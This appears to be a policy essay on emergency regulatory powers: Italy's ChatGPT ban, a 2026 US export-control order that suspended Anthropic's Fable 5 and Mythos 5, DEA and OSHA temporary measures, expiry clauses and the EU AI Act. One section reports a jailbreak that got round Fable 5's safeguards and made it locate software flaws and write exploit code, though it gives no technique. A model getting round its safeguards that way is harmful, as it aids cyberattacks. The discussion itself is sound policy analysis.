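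Checking ages properly also means collecting more data. In September 2023 OpenAI proposed using an outside company, Yoti, which would either examine a user's identity document or estimate their age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years. Yoti promised not to pass any of this data to OpenAI. Even so, it is a little odd for a privacy regulator to make adults submit a selfie or an identity document to use a chatbot.

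The Garante has continued to act against chatbots. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, €158,000. The faults included weak safeguards for minors and poor age checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. An ordinary fine after an investigation, like this one, is a more suitable way to test a broad reading of the law than an order signed by one person.

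The case for the Garante depends on what would have happened if it had done nothing. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also looked into ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision about its launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. The forum credits the Italian ban with the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age check that OpenAI introduced within weeks. It also argues that pressure from European regulators led OpenAI to set up a base in Europe, and that OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily.

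That last claim goes too far. OpenAI told the Court of Rome that it had created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order, and it had drafted an assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks in February, so it was evidently already preparing for European law. But preparation can take years without a deadline, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have let Italians opt out of training by the end of April if it had not been banned.

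Ireland's authority later got comparable results with less drastic methods. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. That August it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the social network X from using such posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Because it went to court, the regulator had to explain the urgency to someone outside its office, which Stanzione never had to do.

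## The US export-control order against Anthropic's models

The Garante took at most ten days to stop ChatGPT and published its reasons, though they were thin. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped two models made by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, three days after their release, without publishing anything. It used export controls, which are laws meant to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreigners who should not have them.

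### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Because attackers could use the model as easily as defenders, the company offered it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement alarmed the US administration, which had until then opposed most AI regulation.

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order required officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models were "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before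 releasing them to other partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for new models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

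At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying it now needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later sued over the order on behalf of a customer. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

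The shutdown also hurt US allies. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out that they had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that talks had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

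In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally changes them by publishing a rule. But it can also privately inform a single company that a particular export now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment beforehand.

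According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS usually sends a letter telling an American maker of chips or chip-making equipment that it needs a licence to sell to particular customers, mostly in China. A public rule often follows. Nvidia received such letters in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Secrecy and speed make sense in these cases because a public warning would give the buyer time to take delivery. The seller loses only a few customers, whereas Anthropic lost every user of its two newest products.

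Few officials have to agree to such a letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. But the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no such review took place before the letter to Anthropic and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both require a controlled item and an export of it.

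A model's weights are the easiest item to control, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. BIS added some weights to its control list in January 2025 but said in May that it would rescind the rule. Lutnick's letter was the first attempt to control the models themselves. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick never identified that item.

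Identifying an export is even harder. The law recognises two main kinds: sending an item out of the United States, and "releasing" technology to a foreign national inside the country, which counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But when someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and the user receives only the answer.

BIS's past statements count against treating access to the models as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet without receiving the code is not an export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which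 would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, letting a foreigner chat with a model is unlikely to count as a release.

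In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued instead that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. This theory is better because answers do reach the user. But it supports controlling only dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter also stopped Fable 5 from giving harmless ones, such as a menu translation.

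The military-intelligence provision also fits badly. It applies to a short list of countries, while the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadian lawyers and British civil servants. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of a risk from foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis "without precedent". The government could argue that spies hide their location, and that a ban limited to Russia and China would be as easy to evade as Italy's block on ChatGPT. That is true, but the same argument applies to nearly every online service, so accepting it would leave the provision with almost no limits.

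The statute requires the department to go through an interagency and public notice process before it identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had done so (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's testimony about interagency review suggests that it had not.

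Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on its face, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Judging by the full text, the order was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights, but probably unlawful as applied to ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone it affected.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate it, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic did not sue. Legion dropped its case once access returned, as its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An emergency order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge can rule on it, so the government can reuse its legal theory even though no court has upheld it.

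### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells computing power to Anthropic and is one of its largest investors. The researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that led Fable 5 to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's side. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort.

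Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night. It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if such a finding were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one.

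Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

These tests come from an interested party, but they are specific, and anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat them. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The government published no test results. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards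 and Innovation (CAISI).

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts considered the safeguards strong even though the department had treated them as an emergency. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's claim.

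Anthropic seems to be right about the particular jailbreak, but the government's first reaction may still have been reasonable. On a Friday afternoon, officials knew that someone had got past some of the safeguards on a model whose maker considered its full abilities too dangerous for the public. They could not yet know whether the method would go further. That could justify stopping the model for a few days while experts repeated the test, but it is much harder to see why Fable 5 had to stay off for 18 days.

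### The charge of retaliation

Anthropic and the administration were already fighting in court. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, the President and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products and barring defence contractors from doing business with it.

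The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later reviewed the evidence for those measures, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim".

Because of this dispute, many people suspected that the June order was another punishment. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before its release, and that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened anyone and saw the order as another attempt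 by the administration to hurt a company it disliked.

There are decent replies. The warning came from Amazon, which had a large financial stake in Anthropic. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call, though he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, with which it was on good terms, to hold back a model. The government restored Anthropic's models in less than three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute was still going on.

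Officials were probably alarmed at the start. But the old quarrel may explain why they chose a total ban with 90 minutes' notice instead of spending a weekend working with Anthropic on a fix. Nobody outside the government can determine their motives, because Lutnick stated a risk in his letter without giving the facts behind it.

Pretext, the use of a power for a reason other than the stated one, is an especially hard form of mission creep to detect, because an order issued to punish a critic can look exactly like one issued to stop a cyberattack. When OSHA applies a workplace duty to a whale show, by contrast, everyone can see that the power has reached a new subject. The practical defence against pretext is to make officials record their evidence at the time, so that others can later compare it with how they treated similar products from other companies.

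The terms of 30 June are a clearer case of creep, whatever the motive. A jailbreak of one model led to terms that gave the government a say in the release of models that did not yet exist. As in Italy, the company affected could not easily refuse because its main product was offline.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users this was "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The government cleared a broad release around 8 July.

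Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House finished its voluntary framework in August and went through it with developers on August 4, but had no plans to publish it. The framework is unclassified, although the tests and the threshold for coverage are classified. An official quoted by The Next Web said that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

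Part of the government's private AI rulebook has leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the White House briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that a mixture of officials, rather than a single agency, will run the reviews, and that smaller developers fear customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies.

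Leaving out open models is odd for a safety measure, because review before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterwards. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek would probably not have taken part, but American ones might have.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, Hale (2026) reported that September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There are good reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but it is harder to justify hiding which official decides, how long the decision may take and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

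### Whether this is a licensing system

Critics on both the left and the right think the United States now has a licensing system for frontier models, though the government refuses to call it one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June executive order had in effect made approval compulsory, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called the arrangement "an ad hoc licensing regime". The liberal Center for American Progress agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

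The government answers that the framework is voluntary and that Section 3(c) of the executive order rules out a licence. The June letter probably did not contradict that section in law, though the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. Section 3(c) provides only that its own part of the order creates no licensing power, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Section 3(c) therefore did not protect Anthropic from a letter based on export law, and it would not protect another developer from one.

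Kessler nearly conceded the critics' point when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may lawfully skip the review, but it has seen what can happen to a model the government dislikes. For the largest American companies, the review is therefore a licence requirement in most practical respects, though two cases in one month do not show how consistently officials have applied it since.

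A formal licence would be less frightening, because an applicant usually gets a published test, a deadline and an appeal. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) had argued the year before that only Congress could give an agency the power to approve models, but they also worried that normal rule-making would be too slow for AI. That concern is the best argument for something like an "is informed" letter, because the government can't wait for a comment period if a model turns out to be dangerous three days after launch.

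### What the letter left out

Lutnick could have acted just as fast under a better law. A published trigger would have taken no time on the day. Anthropic itself acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action, and it is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
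- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would have scored low on at least the first two. A regulator should not let developers write the scale that determines when it may stop them, but it could publish a similar one of its own without revealing any jailbreak technique.

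The letter also had no expiry clause; it applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Unlike the Garante's second order to OpenAI, it did not list what the company had to do. The four House members asked what the criteria were for lifting it and who would decide. If the order had lapsed after 14 days, the department would have had to justify renewing it on 26 June. By then it was satisfied enough to let selected partners use Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, so it would have had to explain why the public still could not use Fable 5.

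Nobody outside the executive branch reviewed the order while it was in force. Anthropic negotiated rather than sued, which was probably sensible for a company that needed its models back quickly and will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release. A review that starts only when the company sues is therefore a weak check. The law could require the department to take its evidence to a judge within a few days of the order, whether or not the company objects. American judges already examine classified evidence in private when the government wants to conduct surveillance for national security, so secrecy is not a good reason to exclude them. Bills introduced since June would replace such improvised orders with a statutory power, but for now the department can send another letter on the same terms.

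## Temporary bans that expire, from new drugs to workplace emergencies

Unlike the order against Anthropic, measures taken under two older American emergency powers have an expiry date. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can ban a newly invented drug for two years while scientists study its effects, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can impose an emergency workplace standard that it must replace within six months. Both powers are old enough to show whether a deadline stops an emergency measure from growing or becoming permanent.

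### How the DEA bans a new drug

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Nobody may legally make, sell or possess them outside approved research. To add a drug permanently, the DEA must get a scientific evaluation from the health department and complete a formal rule-making. Meanwhile, a chemist can alter one part of a banned molecule and sell the result. Congress responded in 1984 by allowing temporary bans.

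The DEA can impose a temporary ban if it finds that doing so is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", according to a notice on govinfo. It must first publish its intention and its reasons, notify the health secretary and then wait at least 30 days, under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw. The ban lasts two years. The DEA can add a third year only if it has already started the process for permanent control.

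Congress doubled those limits in 2012, from one year plus six months, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile. Although an expiry clause limits the agency, the legislature can always loosen it.

The statute bars courts from reviewing a temporary ban directly. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the power partly because anyone prosecuted under a ban can challenge it as a defence. This is a poor substitute for an appeal, since a person has to risk prison to challenge the ban.

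### The ban on fentanyl-related substances

Fentanyl is a powerful synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain, so it is in Schedule II. Illicit chemists have made many variants of it. On 6 February 2018, 39 days after giving notice, the DEA temporarily put a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. Earlier bans had generally named particular drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), but this one covered any chemical whose structure fitted a description. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knew the effects, addiction risk or possible medical uses of many of them.

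That lack of evidence seems to have stopped the DEA from making the ban permanent itself. On 6 February 2020, when the two years were up, Congress extended the ban to May 2021. It then passed several more extensions while members argued over rival bills. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* made the ban permanent on 16 July 2025, almost seven and a half years after it began.

The main argument for banning the whole class is that a government banning one molecule at a time always lags behind new drugs. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, one of the law's sponsors, said the law would keep "deadly fentanyl knockoffs" out of Iowa's communities. Prosecutors could already use an older provision that treats a drug similar to a banned one as a Schedule I drug if it is intended for human consumption. But they have to prove the similarity in each case, and the DEA considers this less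 effective than a ban. A structural definition also gives chemists fairer notice of what is banned, because anyone with the training can check a molecule against it.

Chemical structure is only a rough guide to danger. The definition may cover chemicals that have no effect, and it misses dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl, such as the nitazenes. Such errors are serious because trafficking 100 grams or more of a fentanyl analogue carries a minimum of ten years in prison. The Washington Stand cites 348 such trafficking offences in a year, with an average sentence of 94 months. Critics also fear that people will go to prison for carrying a substance they could not identify. Ju Nyeong Park, a medical researcher at Brown University quoted in FEDagent's *HALT Fentanyl Act Signed into Law as DEA Updates on Drug Seizures*, called the approach a return to failed policies without evidence behind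 them.

The class ban was easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent one. Waiting for tests on thousands of chemicals would have left sellers free to switch to another one. But after seven years, Congress could at least have provided a quick way to remove any chemical that turned out to be harmless. Several rival bills did so, but the final law did not. The law did make research easier, which should help scientists find the harmless chemicals. A scientist with a DEA registration who is doing federally funded work can now start on a new Schedule I drug within 30 days of notifying the agency.

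This was mission creep. A power to ban single drugs for two years expanded into a power to ban a whole class permanently. The threshold for using it arguably fell too, since a hazard from some of the chemicals justified a ban on all of them.

Still, the deadline did some good. NHTSA extended its crash-reporting order by amending it, but the DEA had to go back to Congress, where members had to vote in public. The DEA also kept banning particular fentanyl variants permanently through the ordinary process when it had enough evidence. A limit of two or three years seems to suit a single drug, which scientists can study in that time, but it could not work for a class of drugs that nobody was going to finish testing.

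### Britain's one-year orders and blanket ban

British ministers received a similar power in 2011. The Home Secretary can ban a drug for up to 12 months if people are misusing it, or are likely to, and the misuse could cause harm. Ministers must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an independent expert body. The ban can take effect at once, but it lapses unless Parliament approves it within 40 sitting days.

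The first order, in April 2012, covered methoxetamine, which dealers sold as a substitute for ketamine. Permanent control followed within a year. An order lasts at most 12 months, but ministers can make a second one for the same drug, as they did in 2016 for the stimulant methiopropamine.

The British orders are more lenient about possession than the American bans. While an order lasts, it is a crime to make, import or sell the drug, but not to carry some for personal use. If the scientists later decide that the drug was fairly harmless, the mistake will have cost sellers some money but won't have given users a criminal record.

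One-year orders did not keep up with the chemists either, and Britain then went much further than the United States. Since May 2016 the Psychoactive Substances Act has banned the supply of almost anything that people take for its effect on the mind, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. A definition based on effects can cover new molecules that one based on chemical structure would miss, but somebody has to prove the effect. Before the Act came into force, ministers had to accept advice that it did not cover poppers, a party drug that acts mainly on blood vessels.

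The Act has no expiry clause. Parliament instead required a review within 30 months, which the Home Office published in 2018. The review found that high-street shops had largely stopped selling these drugs, but street dealers had taken over much of the trade and homeless people were still using them. A review produces information, as a renewal debate should, but the Act stays in force unchanged if ministers ignore it. But possession remains legal outside prisons, and the Act has no mandatory minimum sentences, so an overbroad definition does less damage than in the American law.

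### Emergency temporary standards

The 59 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022). Under section 6(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the agency can skip the notice, comments and hearings if it finds two things:

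1. Workers face "grave danger" from toxic or harmful substances or agents, or from new hazards.
2. An emergency standard is necessary to protect them.

An OSHA emergency temporary standard takes effect as soon as the agency publishes it. It also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which OSHA must issue within six months. Because this power covers "new hazards", it suits unforeseen harms better than the general duty clause, which covers only recognised hazards.

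OSHA has issued eleven emergency standards in its history, with these results:

| Result | Standards |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged it | Asbestos (1971), vinyl chloride (1974), the pesticide DBCP (1977) |
| Court refused to block it | Acrylonitrile (1978) |
| Court upheld most of it | Fourteen carcinogens (1973), two of them struck out |
| Court blocked it | Organophosphorus pesticides (1973), diving (1976), benzene (1977), asbestos (1983), Covid vaccination and testing (2021) |
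| OSHA withdrew it after six months | Covid in health care (2021) |

Courts blocked five of OSHA's eleven emergency standards outright and part of a sixth. The 1983 asbestos case shows how an expiry clause can limit an agency's power. OSHA wanted to lower the amount of asbestos that workers could breathe, and claimed that exposure during the standard's six-month life would eventually kill 80 of them. A federal appeals court found too little support for that figure. It also thought the standard was unnecessary because existing rules required respirators.

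A worker who breathes asbestos for thirty years may well die of it, but it is much harder to prove how many deaths six months of exposure will cause. If judges weigh the danger only over the life of the order, a short order is easier to justify for hazards that kill quickly than for those that kill slowly. OSHA did not issue another emergency standard for 38 years.

Voluntary action by companies can also remove the grounds for an order. In 2006 two unions asked OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring for microwave popcorn that researchers had linked to a severe lung disease. OSHA later said it might have been able to show grave danger. But food companies were already cutting back on the chemical, so the agency would have struggled to show that a standard was necessary.

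Before 1980, OSHA replaced five of its emergency standards with permanent ones within a year. Since then, Congress and the courts have added so many steps to rule-making that OSHA has no realistic chance of meeting the six-month deadline for a permanent standard. The statute is unclear about what happens if OSHA misses the deadline, and no court has decided whether the agency could extend an emergency standard.

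OSHA's temporary standard for health-care employers, issued in June 2021, required a Covid plan, distancing and better ventilation. In December, as the Omicron variant was filling hospitals, the agency withdrew nearly all of it, noting that six months had passed without a permanent standard. It kept the requirements to record and report cases, which it said rested on a separate power with no time limit. OSHA abandoned the permanent standard in January 2025. The expiry clause prevented mission creep, but it ended most of the protections because the permanent standard was late, while Covid was still a danger.

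### The vaccine-or-test standard

On 5 November 2021 OSHA issued a second Covid standard, which told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or, for anyone unvaccinated, weekly tests and masks. The standard covered about 84 million people, and OSHA estimated that it would save over 6,500 lives and prevent 250,000 hospital admissions in six months.

A federal appeals court suspended the standard the next day. A lottery then sent all the challenges to another appeals court, which reinstated the standard on 17 December. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it again by six votes to three, and OSHA withdrew it twelve days later. Formally, the justices decided only that the challengers were likely to win.

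The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace safety, not over public health generally. People can catch Covid at home, at school or at a football match, so for most workers it was not an occupational danger. A summary of the ruling by the National Association of Attorneys General gives two more reasons: OSHA had never issued a rule of this kind in half a century, and a vaccination, unlike a hard hat, "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". The majority therefore wanted clear authorization from Congress. It accepted that OSHA could protect people whose jobs carried a special risk, such as laboratory researchers who handle the virus or staff in very crowded workplaces.

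The three dissenters answered that the standard fitted the statute perfectly because Covid was a new hazard and a grave danger, and workers were catching it at work. They also argued, in the dissent quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022), that nothing in section 6(c) limits OSHA to dangers that exist only at work.

The dissenters had the better reading of the statute's words, since OSHA already regulates fire and noise, which also exist outside work. But the majority reasonably worried that OSHA could regulate most of daily life if its authority covered any danger that people also meet at work. The six-month limit did not save the standard, and it shouldn't have counted for much, partly because a vaccination can't be undone when the order expires. A temporary order to delete an AI model would also have permanent effects,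 unlike an order to switch it off for a month.

The ruling suggests that general words such as "new hazards" may not be enough if a regulator uses an emergency power over AI for something very large. A legislature that wants the power to cover a model with hundreds of millions of users should say so in the law.

### The case for laws that expire

Jacob Gersen, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the general case for expiry clauses in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He points out that they have a long history. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force lawmakers to debate the need for an army and vote in front of their constituents.

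Gersen's argument has three main parts:

- **Better information.** Lawmakers who must decide again in three years will know more by then. This matters most when the first decision has a high chance of being wrong.
- **Less overreaction.** People tend to overestimate a danger that is new, vivid or recent, and politicians can rarely resist the demand to do something. A temporary law lets them act without committing the country for good.
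- **More honest lobbying.** A company that misleads lawmakers now will need their votes again at renewal. Investors in start-ups pay out money in stages for a similar reason.

Gersen acknowledges that lawmakers may scrutinise a law less because it is only temporary, and that they may ignore what they have learned since passing it. Congress kept a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992, and let a ban on some assault weapons lapse after ten years. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm.

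Kysar (2011) was less hopeful, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that expiry clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The law blog post *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* quotes the view that lawmakers do not systematically grant more authority in a crisis than a rational legislature would. But the post's own example supports Gersen. When parts of the Patriot Act, the US anti-terrorism law of 2001, came up for renewal in 2006, Congress added privacy protections.

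The fentanyl ban fits Gersen's theory only in part. The repeated debates probably helped produce the easier rules for research, but Congress still knew little about most of the chemicals when it banned them permanently. The emergency standards fit the theory worse, because OSHA, not Congress, has to finish the second stage, and six months is too short to learn much or write a permanent rule.

### Renewal by rising majorities

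In *The Emergency Constitution*, written after the attacks of September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) argued that terrorists were unlikely to destroy an established democracy, but that a frightened one might permanently give up its own liberties. He thought an ordinary expiry clause was too easy to renew. In Israel, for example, states of emergency expire after a year at most, but a bare majority in parliament can renew them indefinitely, and the country had been in one since its foundation in 1948. The Roman Republic was stricter, appointing about ninety dictators over three centuries, each for a non-renewable term of no more than six months.

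Ackerman's solution, the "supermajoritarian escalator", makes each renewal harder than the last. In the version he described in The American Prospect, a president could declare an emergency alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of both houses of Congress could continue it for two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. After about six months, just over a fifth of the members could end the emergency. Ackerman said he was not attached to the exact numbers.

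David Cole, then a law professor at Georgetown University, raised three objections in *The Priority of Morality* (Cole, 2004). He argued that Ackerman expected too much of legislatures and too little of courts, since Congress usually rallies behind the president in a crisis. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each declared emergency, but by 2004 Congress had never done so. Cole also doubted that one voting procedure could solve all the problems of emergency power. Finally, he pointed out that the escalator assumes threats will be short, while terrorism might last for decades.

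The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the 1976 Act lets an emergency continue if Congress does nothing, while under Ackerman's plan inaction would end it. The last objection is the most serious for a regulator. A dangerous drug or an AI model that can break into power stations does not become safer just because eight months have passed. If the threat persists, the escalator lets a small minority remove protection that most people still want.

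The votes on the fentanyl law give a rough idea of how Ackerman's escalator would have worked. The law passed the Senate by 84 to 16 and the House by 321 to 104, or about 76%. Only the Senate vote would have met his 80% threshold, so an escalator applied to the earlier extensions might well have ended the temporary ban. Congress could still have passed the permanent ban, because an ordinary law doesn't need an 80% majority. Unless the rising thresholds also apply to permanent laws, they give supporters of an emergency measure a good reason to make it permanent before the temporary period has produced the evidence it was meant to provide.

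## The EU AI Act's powers over AI that obeys the rules but is still dangerous

Congress wrote the American emergency powers over drugs and workplaces decades before anyone had to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI directly, and one of its articles lets an authority act against a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous.

The Act regulates AI mainly through lists. It bans a few practices, such as rating people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Systems on a second list count as "high-risk" and must meet detailed requirements before they go on sale. That list covers safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and specific uses in eight areas, including education and justice. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems face few obligations.

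Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must assess and reduce the dangers those models pose across the EU. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, meaning the products that people use.

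Four articles deal with AI that turns out to be dangerous:

| Article | Trigger | Who acts | What they can do | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | A system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and breaks the Act | National authority | Order a fix, withdrawal or recall, then ban the system | At most 15 working days for the company to comply |
| 82 | A high-risk system obeys the Act but still presents a risk | National authority, with review by the Commission | Order the company to remove the risk | Set by the authority |
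| 90 | Scientists suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level | Scientific panel | Alert the AI Office | None |
| 93 | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Commission | Request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |

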